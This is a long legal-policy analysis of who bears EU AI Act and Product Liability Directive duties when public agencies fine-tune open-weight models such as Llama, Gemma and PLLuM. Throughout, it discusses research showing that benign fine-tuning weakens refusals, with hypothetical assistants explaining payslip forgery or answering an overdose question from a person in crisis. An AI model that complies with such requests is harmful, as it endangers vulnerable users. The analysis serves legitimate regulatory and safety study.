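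The family name is a poor guide to the licence of a Mistral or Qwen model. TechWyse's *Google DeepMind Releases Gemma 4 Open Models Under Apache 2.0 License* described both families in April as using Apache 2.0, but each developer has also released some models under its own, more restrictive terms. When Lambert wrote in mid-October, Mistral had announced Mistral Large 4 but not yet released its weights. An agency should record the licence of the exact file its contractor downloads.

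### People who never accepted the licence

A licence binds only the developer and those who accept it. The shopkeeper who pays a penalty because of the revenue agency's wrong answer did not accept Google's licence, so its exclusion of damages does not bind him. He may still have trouble proving, under the law on harm, that Google did anything wrong. The parties also cannot exclude some kinds of liability by agreement, which is why Google limits its exclusions to what the law allows.

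Regulators aren't parties to the licence either, so a developer can't use it to excuse itself or a modifier from a statutory duty. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption doesn't cover frontier models.

The licence still affects who bears the final cost. If the shopkeeper recovers money from the agency, the agency may want to recover it from Google, but the exclusion could defeat that claim. The agency would then have to claim against INSAIT or Information Services, and those claims would depend on its agreements with them.

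### What developers could still do

Developers have a strong practical argument for terms like these. Google counted more than 100,000 variants of Gemma in April, and *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) marked the billionth download in August. No company could test every variant in every language. A developer that publishes its weights also loses the usage data it would collect from a hosted service, as Futurum Group notes in Meta's case. Google presents the loss of control as a benefit to users, who can run and change the model privately. A government that chose open weights to keep a foreign company out of its systems has little ground to complain that the company doesn't monitor them.

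The argument is weaker for what developers do before release. They choose to publish the weights and encourage people to change them, and in announcing Gemma 4, Google specifically invited public institutions to build services for citizens. Developers also know from published research that refusals are fragile. Google could run a test like Cao and colleagues' English-language one on Gemma, in several languages, and publish the results without having to see 100,000 variants.

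Meta has accepted part of this responsibility. Its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), explains that the model received additional safety training because its weights are open, and reports strong safeguards across the risks measured. It also recommends a tool for tuning the model further, but doesn't state whether the added safeguards survive that tuning, which is what a contractor most needs to know.

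Developers do publish advice on safeguards. In a model card that Lambert quotes, Meta recommends using Muse Spark Open within a larger system, "with additional guardrails suited to the specific use case". For Llama, Meta refers businesses to its Developer Use Guide, and Google's *Gemma 2 model card* links to a Responsible Generative AI Toolkit. Broadly, both guides advise anyone who modifies a model to decide what the service must not produce, test the tuned model against that policy, including with adversarial prompts, and filter requests and answers.

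A contractor who followed this advice would probably have caught the payslip problem. But the licences don't make the advice binding, and INSAIT can't learn from a general guide how many of Gemma's refusals to expect after a merge or how many safety examples to add in Bulgarian. Google could supply a set of harmful and harmless test questions in the languages it advertises, with the original model's scores, so that anyone modifying the model could quickly see what had changed. It could also have asked INSAIT for that comparison in return for the computing credits.

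## The EU AI Act: who counts as provider after fine-tuning

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places most of its duties on the *provider* of a model or system, and a licence cannot remove those duties. After fine-tuning, the provider could be the original developer, the contractor or the agency. Fine-tuning a model for a typical government service usually does not create a new provider of that model.

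### Models and systems

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and AI systems. Llama-3.1-8B is a model. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The benefits assistant is a system because the contractor has added a chat window and a server to the fine-tuned model.

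A provider is a person, company or public authority that develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and releases it under its own name, even free of charge. A ministry can therefore be a provider without employing any engineers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat an organisation that commissions a model from another and releases it as the provider. If a consortium releases a model, the provider is usually its coordinator. The guidelines count both uploading a model to a public download site and building it into a mobile app as releasing it.

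On these examples, the provider of PLLuM would be the Polish ministry, which commissioned the models and publishes them on its own account. The ministry could object that the Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", since it gives PLLuM away. The definition includes free supply, but the guidelines don't cover a ministry that publishes a model as a public good. The ministry has not made this objection, and it names itself as provider in its training-data summary. But under the Commission's test, PLLuM probably has no new provider.

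### The one-third test

The Act doesn't specify when a modified model gets a new provider. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed that a modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale harm of a kind specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission's indicator of a significant change is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

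A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't. These are a third of 10²⁵ and a third of 10²³, respectively. The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose above 10²³ operations.

A modifier that counts as a provider must document its own changes and training data, but not the whole model. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, assess that risk and reduce it.

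For some large language models that use all their parameters for every token, as Llama 3.1 does, the guidelines accept a simple estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four to calculate how to change the parameters. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the original training took about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The table compares this with continued pre-training on PLLuM's full corpus of 140 billion tokens, and with a LoRA run on 1,600 examples, the number Cao and colleagues used, assuming 250 tokens per example.

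| Modification | Operations | One third of the original | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, LoRA on 1,600 examples | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 0.000003% |
| 8B model, full Polish corpus | 6.7 × 10²¹ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 0.9% |
| 70B model, full Polish corpus | 5.9 × 10²² | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.9% |

The LoRA figure is slightly too high, because training with LoRA skips some of the arithmetic for the weights it doesn't update. Even at that figure, the contractor could repeat the run 12 million times before reaching a third of Meta's training compute.

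When a modifier trains the whole model, the number of parameters cancels out, and the test depends only on how much text the modifier uses relative to the original training. To become the provider of a modified Llama 3.1, a government would need to train it on about 5 trillion tokens. The PLLuM team had fewer than 200 billion. Few languages have enough text for a national project to reach this threshold, which rises as developers train their original models on more data.

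The fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²² operations, which applies when a modifier can't estimate the original model's training compute, can give the opposite result. The 70B run is above that threshold but far below a third of the original compute, so a modifier that couldn't estimate Meta's training compute would count as the provider. The fallback doesn't apply here because Meta's figures are public. The 70B figure is also an upper bound. If the consortium used only the roughly 30 billion openly licensed tokens, the run took about 1.3 × 10²² operations, which is below the fallback too. But for any general-purpose model trained with well over 10²³ operations, a modifier that can't estimate the original compute faces a lower threshold than one that can. A developer can therefore shift duties onto those who adapt its model by withholding its training figures.

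BgGPT raises a further difficulty because INSAIT merged its own weights with Google's. The guidelines include the computation used to train merged weights in a model's cumulative total, but they don't specify how much of it belongs to the modification. The merge itself takes almost no computation.

### Why lost refusals do not count

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether its refusals will weaken. In most of Cao and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, a LoRA run on 1,600 examples weakened the model's refusals. Continued pre-training on the full Polish corpus takes about 350,000 times as much computation, but after the consortium's safety training, the resulting model refused almost every harmful prompt.

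The European Commission chose the threshold because it expected a modification of that size to use a lot of new data, which matters for copyright, and to change the model enough that regulators and later users would need new documentation. It made the threshold relative to treat small and large models alike, since training on the same additional text takes more computation on a larger model. It also wanted conditions that are simple to check. In its published answers about the guidelines, it adds that most people who fine-tune models should be able to do so without an excessive regulatory burden.

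These are reasonable aims. A town hall that trains a model on its bus timetables shouldn't need a copyright policy, and a contractor can calculate before it starts whether it will become a provider. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

The April 2025 draft would have covered more projects. It set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ operations for ordinary models, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reported at the time. The site concluded that no public model had passed the threshold, but PLLuM's non-commercial 12B model, trained on the full Polish corpus, probably took about 10²² operations. Poland's project would therefore have had a model provider under the draft. The benefits contractor still would not have counted as one, because its LoRA run used only about 1/150,000 of the threshold amount.

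Replacing the one-third figure with a test based on behaviour would not be enough, because the standard behind it, which covers generality, capabilities and systemic risk, would also have to change. A model that has lost its refusals is not more general, and it may be no more capable, since it already had the knowledge to explain how to forge a payslip. Systemic risk concerns only the most advanced models. A court could perhaps read "capabilities" to include what a model will do for an ordinary user, but that stretches the word.

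One alternative is to sort modifications by technique. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg (2025) that counts minor fine-tuning and system prompts as insubstantial, and major fine-tuning, training on human feedback and attempts to break a model's safeguards as substantial. This is an improvement because it treats an attack on safeguards as important however little computing it needs. But an afternoon of fine-tuning on harmless letters could count as minor even when it removes a model's refusals, although the training on human preferences that gave PLLuM its refusals seems to count as substantial.

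Another option is to measure how fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report on a medical model that recommended urgent care in 29.0 per cent of test cases before fine-tuning and 10.8 per cent afterwards. The sample report cites this drop as evidence of a "substantial modification", a term from the Act's rules on high-risk systems, and notes that the Act sets no numerical threshold for one.

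An agency could report lost refusals in the same way. A regulator that used such a score to decide who is a provider would have to choose the test questions, their language and the size of drop that matters. It would also have to account for the random seed, which alone can change the score. Two contractors with the same data and code could end up with different legal duties, and neither would know its duties until training had finished.

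### Below the threshold

In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick finds nothing in the Act or the guidelines on who is responsible for a modified model when the change is too small to make the modifier a provider. Orrick infers that the original provider may remain responsible, even for the modifier's changes, unless the modifier releases the model under its own name.

This seems hard to apply to open weights, because Meta doesn't know about the ministry's letters and nothing in the Act obliges the contractor to tell it. Orrick advises developers to write reporting duties and audit rights into their licences, but warns that an open-source developer could lose its exemptions by doing so. The guidelines also treat later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, but treat changes by other parties separately. The more natural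 reading is that nobody has to update the model's documentation to cover the contractor's training.

Under Orrick's exception for a change of name, the Polish ministry would be the provider of PLLuM, which is how the ministry describes itself. The ministry may simply be cautious in doing so, but its status could determine who supervises the chatbot in mObywatel. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Commission's AI Office has sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office therefore supervises the chatbot if the ministry is the provider of both the model and the system, while a Polish authority supervises it if the ministry is the provider of the system only.

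Even if everyone who modified a model counted as its provider, the model might not refuse harmful requests any better. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models must provide documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. Only providers of models with systemic risk must test for dangers and reduce them. The ministry would mainly gain a record of what the contractor changed.

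### What open-source developers need not document

Agencies could also learn about refusals from the original developer. The Act normally requires providers to document how they tested a model for the AI Office, and to explain the model's capabilities and limitations to those who build systems with it. But Article 53(2) exempts developers from both duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on use. Exempt developers outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there either. All exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these exemptions apply to models with systemic risk.

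Llama's licence almost certainly doesn't qualify for the Act's open-source exemption. It requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence, and the European Commission lists limits based on the number of users among the terms that disqualify a licence. Meta must therefore provide the full documentation for Llama 3.1, although it has until August 2027 because it released the model before the rules applied. A contractor that builds a system on Llama can complain to the AI Office if Meta doesn't provide it.

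It is less clear whether the Gemma terms that cover BgGPT qualify. The Commission accepts proportionate restrictions aimed at serious risks to safety or fundamental rights, but Google's list of prohibited uses is broader than that, and Google reserves the right to restrict use of the model. PLLuM's non-commercial versions do not qualify, because a ban on commercial use is the Commission's first example of a disqualifying term.

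Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence qualifies for the exemption, so Google probably owes agencies less documentation for it than for Gemma 3. Under the new licence, a ministry has more freedom to modify the model but a weaker claim to know how Google tested it. However, the Commission takes the view that the information on use an exempt developer publishes must cover the model's limitations. An agency could fairly argue that this information is incomplete if it omits the known effect of harmless fine-tuning on refusals, though nobody appears to have tested the argument.

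### Provider and deployer of the assistant

At the system level, the ministry is the provider because it had the benefits assistant developed and put it into service under its own name. It is also the *deployer*, the Act's term for whoever uses a system under their own authority. The contractor may be neither, even though it does the technical work. If the contractor instead sells a finished product under its own brand to twenty ministries, it is normally the provider and each ministry is a deployer.

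By the same reasoning, the Polish ministry is probably the provider of the mObywatel assistant, even though the government's IT centre implements it. Bulgaria's revenue agency probably holds both roles for its internal assistant, unless INSAIT supplies the finished system under its own name.

An agency that is the provider can't leave refusals entirely to its contractor, but the law may require little of the agency on that point. Most of the Act's duties for systems apply only to *high-risk* ones (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Providers of high-risk systems must manage foreseeable risks, test for accuracy and robustness, and assess whether the system complies before they release it. For benefits systems, the provider makes this assessment itself.

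### An information desk and a benefits decision

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An assistant that explains the general rules on housing benefit does none of this, so it is probably not high-risk. If the ministry lets it read an applicant's payslips and recommend a decision to the caseworker, it is almost certainly high-risk.

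In a case between these two, a claimant might type in her rent and income and ask whether she qualifies. If the assistant tells her that she doesn't, she may never apply, so the assistant has in effect decided her case, even though the ministry could maintain that only the caseworker evaluates eligibility. The Act also exempts some listed systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* mentions, alongside the reform, the draft guidelines on classification that the Commission published in 2026. Until they are final, an agency would be wise to keep the assistant from giving individual verdicts or to treat the system as high-risk.

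The same model can be high-risk in one office but not in another. Annex III also covers systems that help judges research facts and law and apply the law to a case. If the planned PLLuM pilot at Poland's Supreme Administrative Court did that, it would probably be high-risk, while an assistant that explains how to renew an identity card would not. Annex III does not list tax administration as such, and the Act's recitals exclude tax authorities' administrative proceedings from the category of law enforcement. Bulgaria's assistant is therefore probably not high-risk either, as long as it only drafts replies and looks up rules.

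This division makes sense for the risk of unfair decisions, but it works poorly for the risk that a model stops refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. An eligibility tool reads forms and returns a recommendation, so citizens may have no way to ask it for forged documents. The public chatbot takes questions from anyone, so it needs reliable refusals more, yet the strictest rules don't apply to it.

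A chatbot's provider must still ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the Digital Omnibus postponed other duties but not this one. Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output as AI-generated in a form that machines can detect. The mObywatel assistant could meet both requirements and still explain how to forge a payslip.

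In one area, the EU now comes close to requiring that fine-tuned models keep their refusals. It has banned the release of systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented, if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Possible safeguards named in the reform's recitals include "refusal training", filters and abuse detection. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, regardless of a system's risk class. It matters little for a text-only assistant, but an agency that offers an image generator could break the law if fine-tuning had removed the refusals and nothing else blocked such images.

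### When Article 25 moves the role

Article 25 transfers the provider's duties for a high-risk system to anyone who puts their own name on one already in use, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A ministry that rebrands a contractor's high-risk eligibility tool therefore becomes its provider, although the parties can allocate the duties differently by contract (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 25*).

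An organisation can become the provider of a high-risk AI system by changing what the system is used for, even if it never changes the weights. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a firm that becomes a provider when it licenses a general chatbot and uses it to rank job applicants. (CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose series receives support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.) Similarly, if Poland's ministry supplied a general PLLuM assistant and a court adopted it for legal research on live cases, the court could become the provider.

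CERRE is less certain about staff who drift into such uses. In its example, a personnel department ranks candidates by hand but uses a chatbot to summarise their CVs, and some staff also ask it to compare candidates. Caseworkers with a general assistant could do the same with benefit claims. CERRE worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. But with too high a threshold, a chatbot could influence hundreds of benefit decisions while the ministry's paperwork still lists it as a writing aid. The ministry can limit such use by giving staff clear instructions and occasionally checking what they ask the chatbot.

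For a contractor that fine-tunes a high-risk system, the key question is whether the change is a *substantial modification*, meaning one that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A provider can therefore include monthly retraining in the original assessment and avoid a new assessment each time. CERRE observes that this lets providers choose strategically how broadly to describe future changes.

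That would be risky if the original assessment tested only one version. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that because the Act requires consistent performance over a system's life, the performance a provider declares should describe the whole training procedure. According to the paper, a full audit of procedures like those it studied takes minutes to hours of computing time, so repeated testing would be a modest burden. But the Act requires the provider to declare accuracy, and a system can remain accurate about housing benefit even if it stops refusing requests it should refuse, so the provider would have to make a point of testing refusals too.

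When a party takes over as provider under Article 25, the previous provider must cooperate. The Digital Omnibus made this duty more specific by including warnings about known limitations and failure modes and, where relevant, access for testing. A system provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Meta wouldn't normally have this duty towards the ministry, since it published a model, not the system.

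Another part of Article 25 may impose duties on Meta. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, which under the amended text expressly include AI models. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. A ministry that built its eligibility tool on Llama or Gemma would seem to need such an agreement with Meta or Google. The ordinary licence, which supplies the model "as is", hardly meets that requirement.

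It is unclear how this would work for a model with a hundred thousand variants. A developer might argue that it doesn't supply a model to somebody who only downloads it, or it might attach standard technical information to the licence. Attaching that information would give agencies a good opportunity to ask how well refusals survive fine-tuning and in which languages the developer has tested them.

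### Dates and fines

The Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems but left the dates for general-purpose models alone.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine model providers; the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans on sexual material; marking of generated content by systems released before August 2026 |
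| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for older models, including Llama 3.1 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including benefit eligibility, and Article 25 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A ministry that introduces an eligibility tool in November 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to make it comply. The ministry loses this extra time if the system's design changes significantly after the rules begin to apply. Neither the Act nor the Omnibus specifies whether another round of fine-tuning is such a change, so an agency that retrains every few months cannot count on the later date.

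A company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms the limit is the lower of the two, so a contractor with a turnover of 2 million euros would risk a fine of at most 60,000 euros. The Omnibus made it a finable offence to breach the duty to cooperate or the duty to have a written agreement.

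Under Article 99, each member state decides whether, and how far, its authorities may fine public bodies for breaching the rules on AI systems. A ministry could therefore face a large fine in one country while a ministry with an identical assistant in a neighbouring country faces none. The article on model providers has no such clause, so on its wording the Commission could fine a ministry that qualified as a model provider. A national authority can also order a public body to correct or withdraw a system. For a ministry that depends on its assistant, the prospect of such an order may be a stronger incentive to comply than a fine, which would only move money from one public budget to another.

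## The EU Product Liability Directive: who pays for a defective fine-tuned model

Fines under the AI Act go to the state, so a person injured by a public agency's AI assistant must claim compensation separately. The main EU law for such claims is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the new Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, so the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a phone, a government server or a company's cloud.

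Suppose a woman loses her housing benefit and writes to the ministry's assistant. She says she can see no way out and asks about taking more of her tablets than her doctor prescribed. The developer's original chat model would have declined to answer and given her the number of a crisis line. But the contractor's training on the ministry's letters has made the model less likely to refuse such questions, and the assistant answers as it would any other. She follows the advice, spends a week in hospital and misses two months of work.

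### When the new rules start

The Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed from 9 December. Older products remain under a 1985 directive that does not mention software. The assistant in Poland's mObywatel app was already running by the summer, so the old rules apply to it at first. Retraining could bring it under the new Directive, because an update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release on the day it happens.

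Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries, including Poland, had a draft. Bulgaria had not published one, but planned to consult the public in August and send a bill to its Council of Ministers in September. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that the Austrian government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December.

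A claimant can lose her case if her country implements the Directive late, because she generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until her country has implemented it. Courts must still interpret existing law in light of the directive as far as the wording allows. DLA Piper's *Product regulation and compliance update series* (2026) dates the Polish bill to 27 May. The text in *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy* (2026), by Poland's civil law codification commission (Komisja Kodyfikacyjna Prawa Cywilnego), keeps the old rules for any product released before the new act takes effect, which is planned for 9 December. If parliament instead passes the act the following March with that clause unchanged, an assistant launched that January would fall under the old rules, contrary to the Directive.

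### What makes the assistant defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. People who ask about housing benefit are often in trouble, so the contractor could have foreseen a message like hers. A notice that the assistant gives no medical advice would not help the contractor much, because under the Directive's recitals (its introductory explanations) a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

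The original model's refusal is useful evidence, but it does not prove that the fine-tuned model is defective, since a court cannot call a product defective solely because a better one exists. The claimant would have to argue that the public expects a government assistant not to help someone take an overdose, and use the original model to show that this level of safety was available.

The contractor's best defence is probably that information, not software, harmed the claimant. The Directive's recitals exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because a reader had injured herself by following an inaccurate health tip in it. The assistant's answer looks similar to that tip, but the software generated the answer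 by running, whereas the newspaper only printed what a person had written. Under the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution". The claimant therefore has the better argument, but her whole claim depends on it, and no court has yet ruled on the point under the new Directive.

### The contractor that fine-tuned the model

The contractor is the manufacturer because it developed the assistant and supplied it for money. It is also liable for defective components it built in, even if the defect was in the developer's model. Both points apply regardless of how much the fine-tuning changed the model.

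The size of the change matters when someone modifies a product that another party has already released. A second company might take over the assistant and retrain it, or a firm might sell a fine-tuned version of Llama. That modifier becomes a manufacturer if it makes a *substantial modification* outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies the result or puts it into service. If product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions:

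- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee;
- it changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

This test suits fine-tuning that removes refusals much better than the AI Act's one-third rule does, because it depends on what the product does rather than how much computation the modifier used. A half-hour LoRA run that makes a model comply with dangerous requests increases the risk and arguably changes the model's performance too. A firm that does this could therefore be a manufacturer under the Directive while remaining far below the AI Act's threshold for a model provider.

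The condition about foresight could have the odd effect of making it easier for a modifier to escape liability when Meta understood the danger better. If Meta predicts in its risk assessment that harmless fine-tuning may weaken refusals, a modifier could argue that the change was foreseen and therefore not substantial. Courts could answer this argument by citing the recitals, which describe any change to a product's "risk profile" as substantial without mentioning foresight. But the recitals only help to interpret the articles and cannot override them.

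A modifier can defend itself by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This works well if a firm retrained the model and the fault was in the login page. It is harder to apply when the fault is in the model's answers, because even with LoRA each answer comes from the original weights and the added weights together. The modifier's best evidence would be that the original model gives the same dangerous advice in response to the same message. But that would only show that the behaviour was unchanged, and a court might still ask which part of the product was unaffected. The contractor in the example cannot use this defence, because it built the assistant.

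A manufacturer is not liable if the defect could not have been discovered even with the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible to anyone. The contractor cannot use this defence just because its engineers did not know about the problem, since anyone who knew the research could have found the defect by comparing the assistant with the original model. If the contractor can still update the assistant, it also remains liable for failing to provide the safety updates the assistant needs.

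### The developer that released the weights

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The recitals describe open-source licences as letting anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software. As under the AI Act, Llama's licence probably does not meet this description and Gemma 4's does. Gemma 4 would still be exempt only if Google released it outside a commercial activity.

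Google charges nothing for Gemma. Under the recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), putting software on an open repository counts as supplying it on the market only if this happens in the course of a commercial activity. The recitals give charging a price and taking personal data for purposes beyond improving the software as examples of commercial supply. Giving away weights to attract customers to a cloud service fits neither example. However, the articles expressly include supply free of charge, and another recital treats products given away in a sponsoring campaign as commercial. *Uzasadnienie*, the official explanation of the Polish draft, justifies liability on the ground that the supplier can profit, directly or indirectly, from the danger that a defective product creates.

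On that reasoning, the Directive covers a company that releases weights for business reasons, and a court would probably agree. It normally does not cover a university that publishes a model for research. If a contractor then builds a commercial assistant on the university's model, the contractor alone is liable for its defects.

A developer covered by the Directive is liable only if its component was defective and made the assistant defective. Meta could show that Llama refused such requests on release, and the Directive excuses a manufacturer if the defect probably did not exist at that point. The claimant could answer that Llama was already defective because its refusals were fragile. Meta encourages people to fine-tune its models, so refusals that disappear after training on a few hundred harmless examples do not survive foreseeable use. This argument is reasonable but untested. Her case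 would be easier if the assistant worked in Polish, because the PLLuM team found Llama's refusals in that language weak before anyone had modified the model.

The Directive's definition of control could make developers liable for far more. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise later from software under their control, and a product counts as under their control if they authorise or consent to someone else modifying it. An open licence authorises anyone to modify the model. Read literally, the definition would therefore make Meta liable for defects in every fine-tuned version of Llama in Europe.

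A court will probably resist this reading. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of another component merely by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it, but the recitals do not address express permission to modify. *Uzasadnienie* adds that producers should not pay for dangers that arose when they no longer had any influence over the product. Google did more for BgGPT than grant a public licence, but providing computing credits and publicity falls short of control.

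The start date may protect Meta anyway, since it released Llama 3.1 in 2024. EU law generally dates each physical item separately, but it is unclear whether each new download of an old model counts as a new product.

### The ministry that runs the service

The directive treats anyone who has a product developed, or who presents themselves as its manufacturer by putting their name on it, as a manufacturer, and the ministry did both. But the product must also reach the public in the course of a commercial activity, and giving free advice about housing benefit does not seem to be one.

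One recital, however, includes "products manufactured for the provision of a service financed by public funds", because supplying them still has an economic character. In the 2001 *Veedfald* case, a Danish public hospital ruined a donated kidney with a fluid that another public hospital had made. The Court of Justice likewise held that public funding did not exempt the fluid from product liability.

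The recital clearly covers the contractor, which sold a product for use in a public service. Whether it also covers the ministry is less clear. The ministry could argue that it was exercising public authority, because only the state administers housing benefit, whereas private hospitals also transplant organs. *Uzasadnienie* would support a Polish ministry on this point, because it says that the additional parties that may be liable act for gain. The claimant should probably sue the ministry as well, but she should not count on winning against it.

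If the ministry's own engineers had fine-tuned the model, there would be no contractor to sue. Poland comes close to this, with publicly funded research institutes building PLLuM and a government IT centre implementing the assistant. The original developers may be the only businesses involved in such a case, and they have the strongest defences. The injured person would then rely mainly on national rules about claims against the state, which the Directive leaves in place.

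### Proving the claim

The woman's screenshot of the conversation and her hospital records should be enough to make her claim plausible, and a court can then order the contractor to disclose relevant evidence it holds. She would want the exact model version, the training data, the system prompt, any filter logs and all tests from before and after fine-tuning. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the contractor to compile the material in a form she can understand.

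Disclosure may not give a claimant all the evidence she needs. A court cannot order a contractor to produce safety tests it never ran. The Directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so if she sues only the contractor, she may not get the ministry's files. Privacy protections can also limit the evidence. The mObywatel team does not link conversations to users, so someone injured by that assistant might have no transcript unless she saved one.

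The Directive then eases her burden of proof with several presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Use in this case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as ordered | Defect | Strong if the contractor withholds its tests; none if it never tested |
| The product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this damage | Defect | Weak, since the AI Act sets few such rules for an information chatbot |
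| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | Arguable; the recitals' example is an exploding glass bottle |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect | Causal link | Useful once she has established the defect |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Probably her best route |

The last presumption suits language models. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of technical complexity, and the claimant need not explain how the system works. One attempt with each model would not be enough, but if an expert sent her message to both a hundred times, and the original nearly always refused while the assistant often complied, that would be strong evidence of a likely defect.

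National versions of this rule already differ. The Directive requires courts to presume the fact, while the Polish draft only allows them to treat it as established. *Uzasadnienie* explains that this lowers the standard of proof, which fits Polish procedure better than a legal presumption. According to Reed Smith, the wording of the Finnish and Swedish drafts may instead make the presumption easier to obtain.

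The contractor could still argue that the woman's own decision caused her injury. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault. Someone who asked a government service for help during a crisis seems to bear little fault, particularly when the missing safeguard was meant to protect people in crisis.

### How the defendants divide the bill

If the contractor and the developer are both liable, they are liable jointly and severally, so the woman can recover the whole sum from either, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. This helps her if the contractor is a small firm with little money. But she may get nothing under the Directive if the contractor is insolvent, the developer has a good defence, and the ministry is not a manufacturer. Member states may set up compensation schemes for people in that position, but they do not have to.

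National law governs how liable parties divide the cost among themselves. The Polish draft makes each party's share depend on all the circumstances, and it rejects the general rule that a party liable without fault can pass the entire cost to one that was at fault. *Uzasadnienie* explains that producers could otherwise shift the whole cost to others and would have less incentive to make safe products.

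Before-and-after tests could help to settle the shares. If a model complied with a share p₀ of harmful requests before fine-tuning and p₁ afterwards, and fine-tuning never turned a bad answer into a refusal, then the proportion of the later failures that fine-tuning caused is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the mildest fine-tuning run that weakened Llama-3.1-8B's refusals raised its compliance rate from 0.7 to 34.0 per cent, so fine-tuning would account for about 98 per cent of the failures. The equivalent run raised Ministral-8B's rate from 24.3 to 46.2 per cent, so fine-tuning would account for about 47 per cent of its failures. A contractor that had fine-tuned Ministral could therefore fairly ask Mistral to share the cost. But these rates are averages over many requests, and a court would want the rates for messages like the woman's.

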